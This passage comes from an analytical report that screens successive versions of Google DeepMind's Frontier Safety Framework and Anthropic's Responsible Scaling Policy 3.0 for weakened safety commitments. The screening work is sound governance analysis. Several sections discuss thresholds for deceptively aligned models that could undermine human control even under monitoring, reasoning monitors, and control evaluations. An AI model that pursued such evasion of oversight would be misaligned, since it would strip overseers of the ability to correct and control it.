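| Safeguards may fall if a rival lacks them | Bindingness, timing | | Listed by Marcus, disputed |
| Evidence of alignment no longer required at Critical | Safeguard | | False alarm |

The questions flagged all eleven listed weakenings, six of which appear in neither of OpenAI's summaries. They also raised five false alarms, three from the threshold question. The result for the release rule is fragile because only the timing question flagged that weakening, and its answer depends on OpenAI's forecast that its models would soon be dangerous enough for the rule to matter.

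## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Each revision added protections, which the company's announcements focused on. The series is therefore useful for finding false alarms, and losses that readers might overlook because most of the news was good.

### The testing schedule

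Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a numerical testing schedule. The company was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design its early warning tests so that a model would trigger them at least one such interval before reaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Even *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of version 1.0 on a web forum, listed the sixfold buffer among the framework's main elements.

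The buffer was only as long as the interval between tests, so a model that narrowly missed triggering a warning could reach the CCL just as the next test fell due. The buffer in Anthropic's first policy did leave some slack. The three-month rule was probably stricter than the compute rule, because a sixfold increase in effective compute takes almost nine months at Anthropic's estimate of 11.8-fold yearly growth.

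Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) omits both numbers for the testing interval. The company now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It kept an alert threshold, meant to warn staff that a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests, but the margin this threshold needs depends on the testing interval, which outsiders no longer knew. The answer to the detection question is "yes", and the answer to the bindingness question is "no", because "aiming" and "intend" both describe goals.

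The answer to the timing question is also "yes". Google DeepMind (2024) had aimed to have version 1.0 "fully implemented by early 2025", but version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, dropped that schedule just as it fell due. When the company announced version 2.0 in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it said it had already applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. It did not say whether it had met the schedule, or that it had dropped it.

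A footnote on test conditions also changed. In version 1.0, a model's capabilities included anything it could do after "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding (the tools and software around a model). In version 2.0, the company would "seek to" equip the model with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". It is unclear whether the augmentations include fine-tuning, so the answer to the detection question is "cannot tell". The words "seek to" are flagged under the bindingness question. Two months later, OpenAI narrowed its own promise to test fine-tuned models.

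### Autonomy and deceptive alignment

Version 1.0 had a CCL for autonomy, which a model reached if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google removed this CCL in version 2.0. It said in a footnote that it believed its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that ordinary release safeguards and security at RAND's SL2 would be enough to address people misusing such a model.

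The explanation is only partly convincing. The new section measures whether a model can work out the details of its situation and get round basic oversight. A model that openly copied itself across rented servers on a criminal's instructions would have met the old threshold, but it might not meet the new one. The threshold and coverage questions therefore both flag the removal. Because the company acknowledged the removal and argued that it did no harm, the reference list records it as disputed. Anthropic had withdrawn its safeguard threshold for self-replication in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in April 2025. Within six months, all three developers had stopped requiring new safeguards on the basis of self-replication alone.

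The replacement section was still a real addition, because version 1.0 had mentioned misaligned AI only as future work. It concerned deceptive alignment, which Google defined as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It set two thresholds:

- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 1:** the model is aware and stealthy enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.
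- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 2:** Google cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's written reasoning.

For Level 1, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning in high-stakes uses. It said developers should then test the monitor with control evaluations, which check whether the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. Google had not yet proposed a mitigation for Level 2.

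### Security that depends on other developers

Version 1.0 described five levels of security but did not match any of them to a CCL. In version 2.0, Google recommended RAND's SL2 for the weapons and cyberattack thresholds, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. This was an improvement because outsiders could now see how much security Google thought each danger called for.

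It is uncertain whether the levels went up or down. The lowest step above "status quo" in version 1.0 corresponded roughly to RAND's level 3, so SL2 looks weaker than any of the heightened levels on the old scale. But Google had never said which step a weapons threshold needed, so the answer to the safeguard question is "cannot tell".

The clearer loss is that the levels bind Google less. Google presented them as recommendations for the whole industry, and added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This clause had no conditions, unlike OpenAI's later clause on rivals, which required OpenAI to publicly acknowledge any change, among other conditions. The bindingness question flags the loss, and so does the timing question, because the clause applied to a framework that was just coming into force.

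Google called security a collective-action problem, meaning that one company's precautions achieve little if others don't take them. The clause covered both theft and testing, but the argument is fair for theft and poor for testing. If criminals can steal an equally capable model elsewhere, guarding Google's copy prevents less harm. But Google can learn what its own models can do by testing them, whatever its rivals are doing.

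Google also weakened its promise to pause, a change that the bindingness question flags. In version 1.0, if a model triggered the tests before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" a pause.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, contains no such sentence. None of the seven questions flags the deletion, because the requirement was already gone in version 2.0. A review before release still applies at a CCL, but the framework no longer mentions pausing development. Someone who screened only version 3.0 would have seen the last step of the removal and had no reason to question it.

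### Thresholds without numbers

The table shows how Google's definitions changed. The wording in the last column is the same in version 3.1.

| Danger | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helps non-experts make known biological threats, or experts make new ones | Gives low-resourced actors a substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event, including with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
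| Help with cyberattacks | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated cyberattacks | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly protected organisations | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on such organisations | None |
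| Faster AI research | Could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI progress, or has done so, to about twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

The change from 1.0 to 2.0 is mixed. Google extended the biology threshold to other weapons, but the threshold question flags its removal of the separate threshold for helping experts create new biological threats.

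The change from tripled algorithmic progress to doubled overall progress is nearly neutral, although the new bar looks lower. By Anthropic's estimates, the computation used in training doubles about 2.1 times a year, and better algorithms add the equivalent of 1.5 more doublings. Tripling the pace of algorithms alone would raise the total from about 3.6 doublings a year to 6.5, which is 1.8 times the old rate. The new bar of twice the rate is slightly higher, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The answer to the threshold question is therefore "cannot tell", both for this change and for the reworded threshold on help with cyberattacks. The timing question, which is imprecise in such cases, flags both changes because tests against the old thresholds were about to begin.

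In version 3.0, Google removed the figures from both of these thresholds. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that deserve the strictest treatment. Tying the misuse thresholds to severe harm fits that purpose, and the weapons threshold now also covers help to medium-resourced actors. But an outsider could argue about whether a model had cut the cost of an attack tenfold, whereas they have no way to measure expected harm "at severe scale", because the framework does not define "severe". The threshold question therefore flags the weapons and cyberattack definitions as less definite.

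It also flags the removal of the threshold for automated cyberattacks. For this change, the answer to the coverage question is "cannot tell". Thousands of automated attacks on small organisations might together cause severe harm and so count under the remaining cyber threshold, but Google does not explain how it adds up harm.

The change to the AI research threshold may matter most. Version 2.0 covered any model that *could* greatly accelerate AI development, but since version 3.0 a model must already have been used to do so. Google recommends SL3 security for such a model, so that recommendation would formally apply only after the model had been in use inside the company long enough to change the pace of research. Google's alert thresholds should give some warning, and the company may use its own data on research progress to judge how close it is to the threshold, but outsiders can't see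 those data. Mowshowitz similarly objected that confirmation under OpenAI's backstop threshold for AI research would come too late.

### What version 3.0 added and what it made optional

Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google labelled the threshold exploratory and did not name the contexts. It recommended only SL2 security because it expected such harm to build up slowly and thought society could defend itself. Even so, Google now had to test for harmful manipulation before a release, which OpenAI no longer had to do.

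The other large improvement was to require safety cases for more deployments. In version 2.0, a governance body had to approve a safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public release without significant restrictions. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to all external deployments and, for the AI research thresholds, to large internal deployments. Flynn and colleagues explained that a model that reached these thresholds could act in ways nobody had directed, and that the company would probably build it into its own AI development, where it could do damage without being publicly released.

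Google also dropped the sentence that made its adoption of the framework depend on other developers, but it widened an exception based on comparisons with other models. Under version 2.0, the company could adjust its security recommendation if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under version 3.0, it was enough that the comparable models had weaker security. Google may also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, and the text does not specify which others. The wider exception is a flag under the bindingness question.

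The announcement did not mention two further losses. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Version 3.0 names no council and no longer requires anyone to approve the response plan, so the authority question flags the change. Version 3.0 also made the section on misalignment "illustrative only". Version 2.0's table of safeguards prescribed the monitor for high-stakes uses, but version 3.0 says it "may be applied" in high-stakes internal uses. The safeguard and bindingness questions flag this change, although the "yes" is debatable because another passage of version 2.0 already used "may".

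### Version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) received an unusually favourable outside review. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a meaningful improvement" and praised its new lower tier of thresholds, higher security standard and clearer description of how Google assesses risk. The reviewer also tentatively welcomed that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, had not written a separate compliance document for regulators.

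The new standard, Security Level 2+, replaced SL2 for the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who do not work for a state. Examples include:

- teams that look for insider threats
- background checks on staff with sensitive access
- checks of training data for tampering
- exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers
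- a response team on duty around the clock

Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had excluded insiders with access from its ASL-3 standard, so on this point the two companies moved in opposite directions.

The reviewer wrote that Google "commits to" the higher standard, which slightly overstates Google's position. Google still only recommends the standard, gives the measures as examples, and can judge a different level of security adequate. Controls that stop one person from reaching the weights alone belong to SL3, the next level up. None of this weakens version 3.0, so the answer to all seven questions is "no".

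Version 3.1 merges misalignment with machine-learning research and development, which might have caused a false alarm because a whole risk domain disappears from the table of contents. The answer to the coverage question is "no" because the combined domain has a threshold for misalignment. That threshold, the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, is Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 in almost the same words. When a model reaches it, Google now promises to reassess the risk periodically and to add safeguards if the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable. Under version 3.0 it had promised nothing for models at this level. The reviewer thought the threshold "notably vague" and perhaps the most important to get right. The complaint is fair, but the vagueness dates from version 2.0.

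The governance section is three sentences long. Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures. The reviewer pointed out that readers still don't know who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. Readers learned more from version 2.0, which at least named the councils.

Google's only announcement was a note added to its September 2025 post, which mentions the lower tier and the fuller description of risk management but not Security Level 2+. Rijo reported Security Level 2+ on an advertising trade site in September 2026, five months after publication. Since Google left its strongest improvement out of its public summary, it was probably not using the summary to hide things, so an omission is weak evidence of a motive.

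### "Significant" against "severe"

Google calls the thresholds in its lower tier Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). They cover "significant but not severe" harm. The one for CBRN weapons shares most of its wording with the CCL above it:

- **CCL, versions 3.0 and 3.1:** the model gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".
- **TCL, version 3.1:** the model gives the same actors uplift that creates a "material risk of CBRN attacks", and the harm from those attacks could be significant but not severe.

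Google does not define "significant" or "severe", so the new tier could add protection where the framework used to require none, or it could give lighter treatment to models that Google would previously have placed above the CCL.

| Duty | 3.0, below the CCL | 3.1, at the TCL | 3.1, at the CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aimed at the danger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal review before external release | No | Yes | Yes |
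| Safety case | No | No | Yes |
| Recommended security | None | No stated level | Security Level 2+ |

Suppose three models would each help someone carry out an attack, and the attacks would kill about 20, 500 and 50,000 people. Suppose also that in September 2025 Google regarded anything above 100 deaths as severe. These numbers are invented because Google gives none. The outcome under version 3.1 depends on whether Google still uses the same threshold.

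| Deaths | Version 3.0 | 3.1, "severe" still starts at 100 | 3.1, "severe" now starts at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No duties | TCL | TCL |
| 500 | CCL | CCL | TCL |
| 50,000 | CCL | CCL | CCL |

If the line stays where it was, the new tier only adds protection, because the model in the first row gets safeguards and a review that version 3.0 did not require. If the line moves up, the model in the second row loses its safety case and its recommended security level.

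The wording of the CCL is identical in versions 3.0 and 3.1, so the text doesn't show that the threshold moved. But the new tier would make it easier to move. Under version 3.0, arguing that 500 deaths were not "severe" would have meant arguing that the framework required nothing for that model. Under version 3.1, someone at Google can make the same argument and add that the model will still get safeguards and a review.

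The answer to the threshold question is therefore "cannot tell". The reviewer noticed the same gap and asked Google to explain the difference between the two kinds of harm, but praised the new tier for managing risks before they become severe and did not call it a weakening. A scorer who answered "yes" out of suspicion would thus have raised a false alarm. Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the CCL and the TCL separately in October 2026, so its staff must have some working distinction between them. Publishing it would answer the threshold question.

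The CCL refers to *expected* harm and the TCL to a *material risk* of attacks, a difference the reviewer missed in describing "significant" and "severe" as the only one between the two definitions. A model might create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. If Google compares that average with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the model is below the CCL. Read literally, the TCL does not cover it either, because the attack itself would be severe. If Google instead counts any added chance of a severe attack as expected harm at severe scale, the model is at the CCL. The public text allows both readings, so one of the most dangerous kinds of model could either reach the CCL or be covered by neither level.

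### Changes outside the changelog

The changelog for version 3.1 has six entries, which cover the improvements. Six other changes raise flags, and the favourable review mentions none of them:

- **Testing new versions.** Under version 3.0, Google had to reassess a new version of a model if its abilities had grown materially. It now also has to believe that the growth could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. This had been the reason for the old rule, and it has become a second condition. The detection question flags it.
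- **Trusted testers.** A new footnote lets Google skip the full assessment before low-risk external releases, for instance to a few trusted testers. A governance body must find the risk acceptable even on the assumption that the model has reached a threshold, which is a sensible limit. The detection and bindingness questions still flag the exception.
- **Alert thresholds.** When a model triggers an alert but remains far from the CCL, Google may respond by changing the alert threshold. Version 3.0 suggested additional assessments in that situation. The detection question flags the change. The timing question does too, because Google already had such a model. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL.
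- **Internal deployments.** Reviews now cover "high-risk" internal uses instead of "large scale" ones. A dozen engineers who use a model to build security systems now need a review, while a thousand employees who use it to draft documents do not. This is probably a better rule, but it narrows the old one, so the safeguard question flags it.
- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 2.** Google removed the threshold for models that can undermine control even under monitoring. It had never attached a safeguard to this level. The threshold question flags the removal.
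- **Yearly updates.** Google will "review" the framework at least once a year, where it had promised to "update" it. The bindingness question flags this, although version 3.0 had also said that changes would follow only where necessary.

The last flagged change is almost certainly harmless, and the one on internal deployments may well be too. Google could explain both in a sentence. The flagged changes to testing would take more explaining, because together they let the company assess fewer releases and move its own warning threshold.

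### Scores

The table leaves out improvements. The answer to the timing question is "cannot tell" for most rules that apply only when a model reaches a CCL or an alert threshold.

| Change | "Yes" | "Cannot tell" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0: Tests "regularly", with no sixfold or three-month interval | Detection, timing | | Unjudged |
| 2.0: Google only "seeks" to test models with augmentations | Bindingness, timing | Detection | Unjudged |
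| 2.0: Autonomy threshold removed | Threshold, coverage, timing | | Listed by Google DeepMind, disputed |
| 2.0: No separate threshold for helping experts make new biological threats | Threshold, timing | | Unjudged |
| 2.0: AI research threshold restated | Timing | Threshold | Unjudged |
| 2.0: Threshold for help with cyberattacks restated | Timing | Threshold | Unjudged |
| 2.0: Security levels are recommendations, and adoption may depend on others | Bindingness, timing | Safeguard | Unjudged |
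| 2.0: Pause becomes optional | Bindingness | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.0: Mention of a pause deleted | | | No flag |
| 3.0: Weapons threshold refers to "severe scale" | Threshold | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.0: Threshold for help with cyberattacks loses its tenfold figure | Threshold | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.0: Threshold for automated cyberattacks removed | Threshold | Coverage, timing | Unjudged |
| 3.0: Model must already have sped up AI research | Threshold | Timing | Unjudged |
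| 3.0: Rivals' weaker security can justify less | Bindingness | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.0: Misalignment safeguards become illustrative | Safeguard, bindingness | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.0: Governance bodies no longer approve response plans | Authority | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.1: New CBRN tier below an undefined "severe" | | Threshold | No flag |
| 3.1: Second condition for testing new versions | Detection | Timing | Unjudged |
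| 3.1: Exception for trusted testers | Detection, bindingness | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.1: Google may respond to an alert by moving the threshold | Detection, timing | | Unjudged |
| 3.1: Reviews cover "high-risk" internal uses, not "large scale" ones | Safeguard | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.1: Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 removed | Threshold | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.1: Yearly update becomes a yearly review | Bindingness | | Unjudged |

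The questions raised 21 flags. One matches the reference list and the other 20 have no published verdict, so the lack of known false alarms means little. The questions also flagged none of the changes the reviewer praised in version 3.1, which is better evidence that they avoid false alarms.

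## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite. The changelog refers readers to an explanatory post for the details. A clause-by-clause comparison doesn't work because most clauses in the new text have no obvious counterpart in the old one.

The table below therefore lists the main commitments of version 2.2 on the left and what became of each in version 3.0 on the right. A commitment may be kept as written, kept in new words, turned into a goal that Anthropic does not promise to reach, turned into a recommendation to the whole industry, or dropped. Where version 3.0 has several passages on a subject, the verdict is based on the strongest promise. The verdicts come from GovAI's analysis and from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduced.

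| Commitment in 2.2 | What became of it in 3.0 | "Yes" | "Cannot tell" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Industry recommendation, binding on Anthropic in two scenarios | Bindingness, timing | | Listed by GovAI and Calvin |
| Withdraw a model or delete its weights if ASL-3 is out of reach | Gone | Safeguard | Timing | Unjudged |
| ASL-3 safeguards for models that help novices make weapons | Kept, but Anthropic only expects them to succeed | Bindingness | Safeguard, timing | False alarm |
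| Novice threshold covers any chemical or biological weapon | Only those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Threshold | Timing | Unjudged |
| Thresholds cover radiological and nuclear weapons | Gone | Threshold, coverage | Timing | Unjudged |
| ASL-4 safeguards expected at CBRN-4, and described before a model gets there | Industry recommendation, with a reworded threshold | Threshold, bindingness, timing | | Listed by GovAI |
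| Security against state-level theft at AI R&D-5 | Goal and industry recommendation | Safeguard, bindingness, timing | | Listed by GovAI |
| AI R&D-4 threshold, with a written case on misaligned models | Threshold gone, case recommended to the industry | Threshold, bindingness | Timing | Listed by GovAI |
| A model counts as over a threshold unless staff can show otherwise | Gone | Threshold, timing | | Unjudged |
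| Full tests at fourfold effective compute or six months | Gone, with regular Risk Reports instead | Detection | Timing | Unjudged |
| Autonomy checkpoint, with self-replication as a further risk | Gone | Detection, coverage | Timing | Unjudged |
| Continuing assessment and tests of cyberattack ability | Gone | Detection, coverage | Timing | Unjudged |
| ASL-2 safeguards for every model | Gone from the text | Safeguard | | Unjudged |
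| Emergency procedures and exercises, including for a training pause | Gone | Safeguard | Timing | Unjudged |
| Board and Trust hear of a deployment decision beforehand | They hear after each Risk Report | Authority | | Unjudged |
| US government hears when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Gone | Authority | | Unjudged |
| Executives decide, and the board and Trust are informed | Board and Trust must approve if the case leans on rivals' risk | Authority | | False alarm |
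| Anonymous reporting, yearly outside review, board approval of policy changes | Kept | | | No flag |

### The promise to hold back

Version 2.2 began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. As a last resort, that meant withdrawing a model, deleting its weights and pausing training.

In version 3.0, most of what remains of this promise appears in a column headed "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic writes there that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. Version 3.0 has no counterpart to the steps for withdrawing a model and deleting its weights. GovAI points out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed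 to meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

The answer to the timing question is yes for both the pause and the higher safety levels. In its explanatory post, Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels" and that its models had in some cases "clearly approached" the thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic, said on the day of publication that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development or restricting it almost as severely. Two years is a loose reading of "about to", but work on that level of security has to begin long before the model arrives.

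In the announcement, Anthropic explains that it has separated its own plans from its advice to the industry, but it never uses the word "pause". Someone who read only the announcement would have to infer that the promise to stop had moved from the plans to the advice.

### Above ASL-3

Anthropic had only ever sketched ASL-4, tying it to CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 and saying little more than that its security should stop theft by state-level actors.

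Version 3.0 has no ASL-4. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the protections it has in place. But it now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. For both novel biological weapons and automated research, it recommends that the industry have security at about RAND's SL4. Its own plans are more modest. For novel weapons, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on how to detect the worst threats early. For automated research, it plans unconventional security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development activity and systematic tests of how its models behave.

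Some of the recommendations are stricter than anything Anthropic has required of itself. Its ASL-3 standard excluded threats from insiders with access, but Anthropic now recommends that developers at the automated-research threshold guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

GovAI concluded that the update weakened only future commitments and left existing protections unchanged. That is a fair account of the protections in use, but the written ASL-3 standard did change. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to demonstrate that attackers were "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to keep measures at least as robust as the present ones and "expects", but does not guarantee, that they will meet the recommended criteria. Since GovAI saw no weakening here, the flag counts as a false alarm,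 though it does reflect a real change in wording.

### Losses that drew little comment

Version 3.0 drops the rule that put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards because of that rule. The automated-research threshold now applies when Anthropic determines that a model has the ability, so an ambiguous test result no longer triggers the safeguards. This matters because Anthropic's main complaint about thresholds is that test results are often ambiguous.

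Version 3.0 also drops two testing rules from version 2.2. The first required a full assessment after a large enough increase in effective compute, whether or not Anthropic planned to release the model. The second required testers to remove safety training that might hide an ability. Anthropic must now publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant new risks. Version 3.0 does not require testing during training.

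GovAI noted that the policy had dropped cyberattacks, as well as radiological and nuclear weapons, without explanation, and guessed that Anthropic now thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. GovAI did not say whether it agreed, so both removals remain flagged, with no judgment on whether they were justified. The revision also removed the last mention of self-replication.

Deleting the autonomy checkpoint, by contrast, may be harmless. The checkpoint was meant to get ASL-3 security ready in time, and Anthropic had activated ASL-3 nine months earlier. Anthropic might explain the missing notice to the US government by pointing to transparency laws that have since passed, which it covers in separate documents.

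### The commitments in Appendix A

A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts from the lower level, and Appendix A lists when it will do more.

If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development and deployment as needed. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. Finally, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort"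 to catch up but will not necessarily delay development or deployment. GovAI welcomed this last commitment, which had no equivalent in version 2.2.

The table compares the two versions for a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | ASL-4 security or a pause | Strong argument for safety or a delay, while the lead lasts |
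| All who are close have strong safeguards | ASL-4 security or a pause | Match their safeguards or delay |
| One is close and careless | May lower safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No duty to delay |
| It cannot tell | ASL-4 security or a pause | No duty to delay |

Most of the loss is in the bottom row. AI companies do not publish everything about their unreleased models or their security, and Anthropic concedes that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky thought the appendix would do little good and little harm. He did not want a rule that made Anthropic stop whenever it lacked proof of its rivals' precautions, because that could force a pause nobody considered sensible.

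The appendix is narrower still because, for now, Anthropic applies "highly capable" only to models that could double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help design a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, but could not speed up AI research that much, would not trigger a delay under any of the scenarios.

### Which promises still bind

The bindingness question is easy to answer when "will" turns into "should", and three passages in the new policy are harder than that.

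The policy's table of thresholds has a column for Anthropic's own plans, and the entries for the automated-research threshold follow the words "We will". One is to "resource and complete" ambitious security research. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents. This one comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", so a scorer who searched for the word "will" would record Anthropic's target as a requirement. The scorer has to follow the cross-reference to answer the screening question, and the answer for protection against state-level theft is then "yes".

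GovAI argues that the competitor footnote had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. On that reading, version 3.0 moved the condition from a footnote to the introduction, but it also made the exception much wider. To use the footnote, Anthropic had to conclude that a particular rival was posing a serious risk and acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models. Until it did so, the safeguards were required. Under version 3.0, the company can proceed without invoking anything, unless its own Risk Report relies on the comparison with rivals. The answer is therefore "yes" even for a reader who thinks the old promise was weak.

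The ASL-3 safeguards are the borderline case. Anthropic must still maintain them, but their success is now an expectation rather than a requirement. An honest developer might well prefer that wording, since nobody can guarantee that attackers will fail.

The bindingness question flagged all four listed weakenings and raised one false alarm. Without it, only the timing question would have flagged the dropped pause, and that answer depends on a forecast. A "yes" does not show how large a change is, since a cautious phrase about jailbreaks and the policy's central promise both received one.

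### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and external review

Anthropic offered two new documents in place of the old commitments. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that the company considers ambitious but achievable. One goal is to build a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do. Another is to propose a "regulatory ladder" of laws that grow stricter as risks increase.

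The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a Roadmap but not to reach its goals. Anthropic promises to report whether it achieved them and to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it could not meet it. All full-time employees, the board and the Trust receive the Roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic has since changed some of the goals, and screening only the policy would miss those changes.

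A Risk Report is due every three to six months. It must cover every publicly available model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks, which at a minimum means any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report the company has to:

- describe the ways its models could cause a catastrophe, the test results and the safeguards
- estimate the risk that remains, in absolute terms and not only compared with rivals
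- explain why the benefits justify that risk
- report where its practice departed from the previous report and which Roadmap goals it missed

Under version 3.0, if Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must also describe its competitors and the steps it has taken to encourage regulation. Version 2.2 instead required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case for regulation.

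GovAI said that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and it particularly valued the coverage of internal models. Mowshowitz has also found such reports revealing, sometimes embarrassingly so for the companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubted that anyone could write a legal requirement for them that a company acting in bad faith would find hard to game. Karnofsky had conceded that nothing in the policy itself forces a Risk Report to be good, and he relied on outsiders to compare one company's reports with another's.

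External review is the check on this, but Anthropic must commission a review only if a report both covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. A report is significantly redacted if the published version omits so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model counts as highly capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

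Once those conditions apply, reviewers may have no financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a report from which the company has removed only what the law or its legal rights require, and they can publish their disagreements. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running pilots. Karnofsky would ideally have set a lower threshold for requiring reviews, but he said the company had little experience with them and few candidates without conflicts of interest. He added that it would be hard to answer a reviewer who judged the company unfairly in public without revealing secrets.

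### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's case for dropping the unilateral promise has five premises:

1. The total risk of a catastrophe depends on all AI developers, so one company cannot make it acceptable alone.
2. If a careful developer pauses and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.
3. The developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and to influence events for the better.
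4. Rivals will probably not pause as well, and governments are unlikely to make them.
5. The safeguards that the old policy demanded at higher levels may be impossible for one company to put in place.

Anthropic concludes that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, and that it should not promise one.

The premise about total risk is true, but Anthropic still contributes to that risk, and a single company's model could cause a catastrophe on its own, for instance if a state stole it.

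Whether the least careful developer would set the pace if Anthropic paused depends on who is close behind. Karnofsky believed that some companies near the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. If the nearest rivals were about as careful as Anthropic, a pause would affect the order of the leading companies more than the level of danger. How much influence Anthropic would lose depends on how long it paused. A company that stops training for two months can keep studying its current models, but after two years those models will be obsolete.

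Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears with rivals and governments "has not yet arisen". As evidence for its concern, it cites governments' slow progress and a shift in attention to competitiveness and growth. GovAI suggested that a pause might change the politics by credibly signaling that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Karnofsky answered that a company would have to stop long before it could prove the danger to anyone else. Nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, and after a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still could not show that the biological risk was high. He expected a pause in such circumstances to look like a false alarm and to help Anthropic's competitors raise money.

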